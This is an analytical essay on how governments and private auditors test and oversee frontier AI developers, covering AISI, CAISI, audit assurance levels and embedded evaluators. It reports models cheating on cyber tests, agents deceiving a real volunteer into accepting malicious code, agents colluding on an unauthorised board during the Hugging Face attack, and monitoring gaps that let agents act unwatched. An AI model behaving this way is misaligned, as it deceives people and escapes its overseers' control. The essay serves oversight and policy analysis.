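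European medical device certification shows the danger of letting a regulated company choose its inspector. Manufacturers of riskier devices must get a certificate from a "notified body" of their choice, usually a private firm that a national authority has approved. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women had received its products. TÜV had plenty of expertise but too little information, because it had announced its visits in advance and PIP had hidden the evidence. The EU later required unannounced inspections and approved notified bodies more strictly. Few qualified at first, so manufacturers of safe devices had to wait too.

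More faulty AI models can pass inspection when developers choose their own regulator. Suppose 10 of 50 models have a serious fault, and there are two licensed regulators, one that finds 90% of such faults and one that finds 50%. If developers know which of their models are faulty, they will send all ten to the weaker regulator, and five will pass. If the government assigns models at random, about three will pass. If it withdraws the weaker regulator's licence, about one will.

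To do that, the government has to find out which regulator is weaker, and neither regulator has a reason to admit that it is. The government could have its own engineers plant faults in models and compare how many each regulator finds, much as the Australian committee could have arranged for breach records to be planted in OpenAI's data.

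## How government AI institutes test models

Britain already employs engineers who could plant such faults. Its government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's job as gathering evidence on the risks of advanced AI, because governments need to understand the technology better to make good policy. AISI has since studied more than 30 frontier systems.

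### From access to publication

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, before its release. Developers give AISI this early access voluntarily. They supply a working version of the model and, for cyber tests, let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. Otherwise, a failed attack might show only that a filter had worked. Switching the filters off lets AISI see what the underlying model can do, but customers who use the model with its filters may not get the same help from it. Many outside evaluators get less access than AISI and have little time or technical information.

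AISI then sets the model tasks. The smaller ones are self-contained puzzles in which the model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, so success is easy to check. AISI sorts these puzzles into four levels of difficulty. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

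AISI also estimates how long each small task would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It uses these times to work out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that this figure holds only for tasks like its own, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the results understate what the newest ones can do.

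A correct answer can also mislead testers if the model cheated to get it. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the hidden data by a route the testers did not intend may score the same as one that solved the task as intended, so someone has to read the records of what the model did. AISI uses software to search these records, and experts examine what the software finds.

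AISI's published reports on Mythos Preview list the number of attempts, the token limits and the main weaknesses of the tests, but do not mention whether Anthropic read a draft or could ask for changes. A minister or judge who wants to rely on such a report should ask about both, which takes no technical knowledge.

Other parts of the work stay confidential, partly for good reason. A developer that had the test tasks could train its model on them, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. AISI's staff also sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to a September 2026 column in Mint. But confidentiality can also protect developers from embarrassment. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* found that AISI had published only two detailed evaluations, although it had tested 22 models, which it did not name. Testers had got round the safeguards of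 every one. Buyers could learn from this that none of these models had reliable safeguards, but not which were worst, and no developer had to answer for a bad result.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

For harder tests, AISI builds simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. One imitates a company's network, and a model has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, tells it to attack and allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

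In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI reported that a newer version completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to take over a second simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

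Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate of about 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more of the nine by chance about 18% of the time. Its success on the second network is further evidence that it was better. But AISI built both networks, and repeating an attack on one network does not show how a model would do on others.

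The test made the attack easier because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. But the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have succeeded more often.

A minister could conclude from the April result that a model now existed that could take over a small, poorly defended network with little human help. One success is enough to show this, although no number of failures would show that a model lacked the ability. The result is a good reason to urge companies to install security updates. AISI itself says the result does not show that the model would succeed against a well-defended bank. The test also does not show whether Anthropic's filters would stop a criminal who used the product, because AISI was measuring what the model can do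 without them.

Suppose a criminal uses Mythos Preview to attack a company, which later sues Anthropic. The judge could use AISI's report as evidence that Anthropic knew, or should have known, that such an attack was possible. The judge would still need logs to establish that the model carried out this particular attack, because the report would not show that. The judge would also have to ask which version the criminal used, because AISI got different results for two versions of the same model.

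### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In July 2026 AISI had to explain a problem in its own testing. It had run seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old cyber range with a new one. It had given the models internet access, mainly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the problem had begun on 25 July.

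AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

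| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 9 out of 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online for them. The other five models' clean record is also weak evidence in their favour. If they shared the 44 runs equally, each had about nine, and a model that misbehaved in 28% of runs would still have a 5% chance of completing nine without an incident.

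AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat going beyond its limits as the only way to solve the task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. But the faulty instructions don't explain every case, since some agents went beyond their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

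A minister could conclude that current models can deceive real people in pursuit of a goal without being told to, and that testers need stricter controls than AISI had. This doesn't show how often the models would deceive ordinary customers, who use them with their filters on. AISI had no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

If the volunteer had accepted the code and suffered a loss, a judge could have used AISI's records to establish what the agent did. It would have been much harder to divide the blame between the developer that trained the model and the institute that gave it an open internet connection. An expert would have to rerun the task with correct instructions on a closed copy of the internet to separate the two causes. The judge should also be careful with the word "deceptive", because it describes what the agent did without establishing what it understood. AISI says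 its evidence is mixed on whether the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

AISI had caused the incident and also wrote the account of it, so an outside check was particularly important. AISI said it intended to ask METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the incident, and Anthropic planned its own assessment of the records. Anthropic has a reason to blame the test's design and AISI has a reason to blame the model, so any point they agree on deserves some weight. AISI also published quickly. A software developer's weblog had quoted its technical report by 5 August, eight days after the discovery (Willison, 2026), whereas OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. By October AISI had tightened the security of its tests, and it ran a later test of the same kind of misconduct entirely in simulation.

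### AISI and CAISI

The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that its new tasks included agreeing on voluntary tests with developers and examining foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses. By October 2026 the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the bill that would establish the center in law still uses the name CAISI.

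| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision, with no statute of its own | Commerce Department's decision, with a bill before Congress |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A very small team |
| Annual budget | About £66 million | About $10 million |
| Place in government | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Commerce Department, with two White House officials as co-managers |
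| Publication in autumn 2026 | Frequent | Stopped |

Both budget figures come from a column in Mint, and official figures broadly support them. The column says AISI received £240 million in 2025. That year's spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four. If the £240 million covers the same period, it comes to £60–80 million a year. In the United States, Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million in 2024 to set up the institute, though NIST may have spent less. At recent exchange rates, AISI has eight or nine times as much money as CAISI.

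Both AISI and CAISI may soon have more money. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an additional £120 million for AISI in the October 2026 budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved the bill on CAISI. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, adds that the bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and that its Republican sponsors hoped to pass it before Democrats took over the House on 3 January.

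Neither institute is independent of politicians, but CAISI is now under more direct political control. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help run CAISI, and that the administration planned to move three of its senior staff to the White House. An official explained that the departments had struggled to coordinate. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The White House may well get technical advice faster this way, but Congress, the courts and the public cannot learn much from tests they never see.

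In July 2026 ministers transferred AISI from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* puts a new taskforce in the same office to spread the use of AI across the public sector. AISI has continued to publish since the move, including results that are awkward for developers. But no law requires it to, so a future prime minister could stop it from publishing without asking Parliament.

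Countries with smaller institutes can draw on some of this expertise. They belong to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which had ten members in early 2025 and has run joint tests. In May 2026 AISI agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* mentions possible staff exchanges. AISI also gives away much of its testing software, which saves other institutes years of work. But if they all use the same software and similar tasks, matching results are weaker evidence that the findings are correct.

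### Testing with the developer's consent

A developer that dislikes AISI's findings can refuse to provide its next model. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling the House of Lords that AISI had early access because developers respected it. The minister meant this as praise, but it also shows how much AISI depends on developers' goodwill. Access may also depend on the US government. In October, WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that AISI was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

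There is some evidence so far that AISI does not stay silent about developers in return for access. It named Anthropic and OpenAI in its account of the July incident. In September it published a finding that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But outsiders see only the findings that AISI chose to publish. They could judge its openness more easily if it published a list of every model it has tested, with the dates, even where the results have to stay secret. Parliament could then ask about any test that had produced no report.

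The developer's consent matters less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested one of these, Kimi K3, and found it weaker at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models. The institutes still need the developer's permission to test the strongest closed models and models that are never released.

The American government has kept its access to models voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licences. A bill introduced in November would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and the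 developer could generally release it only after acting on the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the protection would depend on whether the agency had enough engineers to finish its reviews on time.

AISI cannot penalise developers for what its tests find. In the House of Commons, Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's pre-release tests had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. According to Westminster Brief, a minister argued in the same debate that other regulations already apply when people use an AI system, and that the government had taken new powers over illegal content from chatbots. On this view, AISI supplies evidence and other bodies act on it. This can work if one of those bodies has authority over the danger AISI finds, as the EU AI Office has over systemic risks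 in Europe. Britain has no body with such authority over a model that is dangerous but breaks no existing law. Giving AISI its own powers would fill that gap, but developers might then tell its staff less informally.

Many of AISI's experts used to work for the companies whose models they now test. Mint lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among their former employers and reports that many took a pay cut to join. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, held policy posts at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023. When she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, the government presented this experience as an advantage, according to TechRound. It probably is one, but former employees may also share their old colleagues' assumptions or hope to return to those companies.

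The government funds AISI and also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Ministers see no conflict in this. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the technology secretary argued that the country could not have the economic benefits of AI unless it dealt with the risks. That is plausible for a risk such as a cyberattack on a bank, which would frighten investors, but less so when a finding would embarrass a company that is about to build a data centre. The government also accepts help from the developers. It has set aside £165 million for its new biosecurity programme, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits do not go to AISI, but they give ministers more to lose if an AISI report offends either company.

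The industry lobbied for AISI to get more money. In *Budget Bytes*, techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, called the extra £120 million a "welcome win" and praised AISI as a genuine source of technical expertise. Companies may support AISI because a respected tester makes their products easier to trust, or because they prefer a tester without powers to a regulator. Their support for its budget is consistent with both explanations, and their response to a bill that made its tests compulsory would be better evidence of which is right.

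## How private auditors examine developers

Like AISI, private evaluators need a developer's consent, and most have had less access than AISI. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. The tests of GPT-5 included deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. In this kind of evaluation, the outside group applies its own methods and reports what the model did.

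An audit starts from what the developer claims, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that it needs deep access to non-public information. If a developer claims, based on 3,000 tests, that its agent acts without authorisation in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, an evaluator would give the agent more tasks. An auditor would also check whether staff ran the tests as described, whether they left out an earlier batch, and whether customers get the version that staff tested.

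Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by one part of it. An auditor may find that a product behaves safely while the company's own staff use a version with wider permissions. A new tool or a looser filter can make last month's result obsolete. A company that protects its product well may still secure its model weights poorly, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the product's filters. Auditors therefore have to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

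### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits, based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. The dates in the last column are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and the later ones assume large investments.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | No glaring problem in that system | Already |
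| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also samples of logs, computing records, records of decisions, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Practice matches the documents, if the company is honest | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Also the internals of every model, live monitoring, and anything else that causes concern | High confidence about the whole company | Perhaps early 2027 |
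| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and hardware, with unannounced inspections | No significant deception | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor might spend three weeks running 3,000 further tests of the agent. If the agent passed them all, combining these results with the developer's would lower the upper bound on the agent's failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but only if the developer had reported its own tests correctly.

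An AAL-2 auditor can check some of that reporting by repeating a sample of the tests. If the developer misreported a fraction f of them, the chance that a random sample of k includes at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the tests are misreported, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% are misreported, the chance falls to 45%, and a single mislabelled test among the 3,000 would have only a 2% chance of being sampled. A sample also can't reveal tests that the developer left off the list. The computing records might reveal them, for example by showing enough activity for 5,000 tests, but a dishonest company could alter those records too. AAL-3 therefore requires cryptographic evidence of where the records came from.

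Assessments at the first two levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They accept that some other industries would not call an AAL-1 assessment an audit. Some contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess developers and may gain if audits become normal. But a judge or legislator can use the levels without accepting the paper's recommendations, because an auditor applying them must state what it took on trust.

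An auditor could reach a high assurance level, such as AAL-3, and still report that the company's safeguards are terrible, because the level reflects how confident the auditor is in its findings rather than how safe the company is.

Some current examinations are shorter than is usual even for the lowest level. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio got four days and narrowed its assessment. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, which advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

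### What each kind of access shows

An auditor can query a model to learn how it behaves in the situations the auditor thinks of, unless the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. The model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, can add clues about why it acted. If an agent opens a forbidden file, for example, its chain of thought might show that it misread the customer's instructions, and the auditor can then suggest a remedy for that cause. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

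An auditor with access to a model's internals can study the numbers the model computes as it runs. This might reveal a tendency that never shows up in the model's text, but someone has to interpret the numbers, and a judge or legislator would need another expert to check that interpretation.

Code can reveal weaknesses that an outsider would have little chance of finding by questioning the model. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and question some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched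 all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the patches.

Documents show what a company decided and what reasons it recorded. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review were revised several times as a result. In a later review, METR (2026) drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. METR could therefore check whether the missing passages weakened the argument, which readers of the public version could not do.

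Staff can explain how a company applies its written rules in practice. A release checklist may show that a manager approved an AI agent, while the engineer who ran the tests remembers that the manager had only ten minutes to read the results. Staff can also tell an auditor which documents to ask for. But they may misremember or protect a colleague, so an auditor has to compare what they say with the records.

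### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood had most of these kinds of access when they investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test of their hacking ability. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI, but Reuters reports that the inquiry grew to six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and did not receive a more complete set of transcripts until the last visit.

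Their report, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers thought the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them, rather than steal the answers.

The three team members could not have read all 70,000 messages and files in the six days they visited. Reading one item a minute for eight hours a day, together they would have covered about 8,600, or 12%. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes team member Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the AI agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really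 hard to understand".

OpenAI also redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI, but said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting. Readers might therefore suspect that the tone is milder than the evidence warrants, and give more weight to the report's counts than to its adjectives.

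A legislative committee could sort the findings by how much judgement each one needed:

| Finding | What it depends on | What a committee could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | A count of OpenAI's records | Were any records still missing? |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | A rule for what counts as joining | How many cases did a person check? |
| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring | An interpretation of what they wrote | Would a second expert read the same messages that way? |

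The first finding is the safest to rely on, because missing records would normally make the true number higher. The second could be too high or too low if the AI agents misclassified some cases. The committee has no good way to check the third without another expert who has the same transcripts.

The report may soon matter in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The investigation covers only one of those incidents, so it doesn't show how serious the others were. It could still help the state's lawyers with discovery, because it identifies gaps in the transcripts and passages that OpenAI redacted, so they would know what to request. A judge could let the state's expert read that material under a protective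 order without making it public.

### Promises in September

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and systems. He said they should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

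GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that testing a product from outside is not enough because much of the risk depends on how a company uses its models internally. An assessor on site can also follow up on findings while the company keeps better control of its secrets. The paper recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. The assessments would cover how the company monitors its internal agents, what permissions those agents have, and whether models behave as their developers intend.

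Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that on 22 September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company broke its own rules, because publishing such a finding does not make it more dangerous.

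On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. Each company promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on its safety practices. The accord did not specify how, so a company could probably keep this promise with an assessment as short as SecureBio's.

### Who controls what auditors publish

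The companies and evaluators then had to agree on terms. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One person said Anthropic's position had softened in some of its talks by 8 October.

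Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose that it made major redactions. Under the stricter terms of its summer monitoring pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

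A company has reason to keep its training methods from rivals, but auditors may need a description of them to judge whether the training encouraged deception. If the company alone decides which interest matters more, it can remove an embarrassing fact by calling it a trade secret. More than 200 researchers signed a letter from evaluators asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

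### The two embedded schemes

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November. OpenAI agreed to separate terms with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models.

| Assessor and host | Scope and length | Access | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices, from October | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Narrow categories agreed in advance; METR can object publicly | METR publishes its findings and Anthropic has no veto |
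| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers; six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, test records and monitoring records from that run | Confidential material | After redaction |
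| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, and selected evaluations and transcripts | Intellectual property and other non-public material | One report, with no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Confidential material | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

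Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for doing well. Misbehaviour in a very large reinforcement learning run is worth studying, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. But the agreement would not let METR study a different run instead if it found that one more worrying.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what a company and its evaluators understand about its systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. It withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share this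 when a question justifies it.

Anthropic compares the six to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks but says the comparison is imperfect, according to the French technology site Clubic. The most important difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom than METR, the only organisation in the highest of its three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started in that tier with a review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A court or regulator that reads "independently reviewed by SecureBio" should therefore ask whether Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication.

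Even when a developer has no veto, readers may be unable to check METR's conclusions. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, not only the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

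METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. A legislator reading this is in the position Hardwig described, with good reason to believe that the expert has reasons but no way to examine them. A regulator with the power to demand documents can still use the table as a list of what to request. It could also appoint a second expert to see whether they reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

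### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

Critics think OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. The Transluce staff who take part need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. According to the newsletter thezvi, an embedded evaluator's main job is to check whether the developer follows its own safety commitments, and none of the four will do this.

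OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents its agreements with assessors as a beginning. OpenAI says that the field has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says that its protocols balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

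Starting small is reasonable for a company that has never hosted such a team. Transluce has also secured some useful protections, as it will take no payment from OpenAI, it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and an unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Altman promised a particular kind of access, and Anthropic gave METR something close to it a month before OpenAI announced its pilots. It is therefore hard to argue that the missing standards prevented OpenAI from providing that access. OpenAI's pilots are also too short by GovAI's recommendations, since a six-week assessment cannot be continuous.

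None of these schemes reaches AAL-3, which would let the auditor examine anything that worried it. METR's position at Anthropic looks like AAL-2 with some features of AAL-3. Apollo's four months would be long enough for AAL-2, but AAL-2 also requires interviews across the company and a broader look at its practices. Transluce's pilot is closer to AAL-1 in length, although it includes internal material that an AAL-1 auditor might not see. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves the public least informed about systems like the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

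### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside team. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

The three see OpenAI's November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why the auditors had to do this when Altman had already committed the company to much more. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

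Both accounts could be true, since the researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule at a company that was also retreating from its promise. An outsider can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared, with whom and under which rule. A court could obtain those records if any of the three sued. Without them, the dismissals are poor evidence that OpenAI punished anyone for honesty, but they may still make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

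Apollo's terms could add to that caution. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it some other way, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. These terms protect OpenAI against rumours and mistakes, but they also mean that an engineer who doubts the agent's test results cannot discuss them with Apollo in private. METR had proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

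## How auditors, advisers and officials come to favour the developer

An assessor with all the access it asks for can still judge a developer too favourably. Capture occurs when an overseer's judgement shifts towards the interests of those it oversees because of money, dependence on their information, or a shared outlook. It can affect regulators' officials and legislators' advisers as well as private auditors.

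The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that an industry usually gets the regulation it wants. A few firms with a great deal at stake will organise and offer politicians votes and money for it, while each member of the public loses too little to bother studying the subject. One of his examples was the board that regulated American airlines, which had not allowed a new trunk airline since 1938. If Stigler was right, a licensing scheme for frontier AI could serve the largest developers by keeping smaller rivals out, even if every inspector were honest.

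### Money, information and shared outlook

Stigler was explaining laws, but the people who apply them have interests too. An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please it, and refusing fees does not remove every such reason. Suppose an evaluator at a non-profit earns $200,000 a year and hopes for a job at the developer that pays $800,000. If a harsh report would cut her chance of an offer from 30% to 10%, it would lower her expected pay by $120,000 for each year she might have worked there. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) also point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors who once worked for an AI company may still own shares in it, because staff usually have to wait before they can sell.

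The evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of an industry job leads officials to favour the industry. Von Knebel cites studies in which firms preferred to hire officials who had been tougher than average, so an official who wants such a job may have a reason to learn the subject and apply the rules strictly. Other research found that commissioners who later joined the industry became more supportive of it during their last year in office.

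Informational capture works even on overseers who have nothing to gain, and it can mislead an official who dislikes the developer as easily as one who admires it. A company can select the evidence it supplies, or supply so much that officials cannot find what matters. Either way, officials base their decisions on the company's evidence because they have no other.

Employees can fill some of the gaps if they feel free to talk. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed his account of the dismissals and said it was committed to working with outside assessors. If Balesni is right about his former colleagues, those assessors will hear mostly from people the company has chosen.

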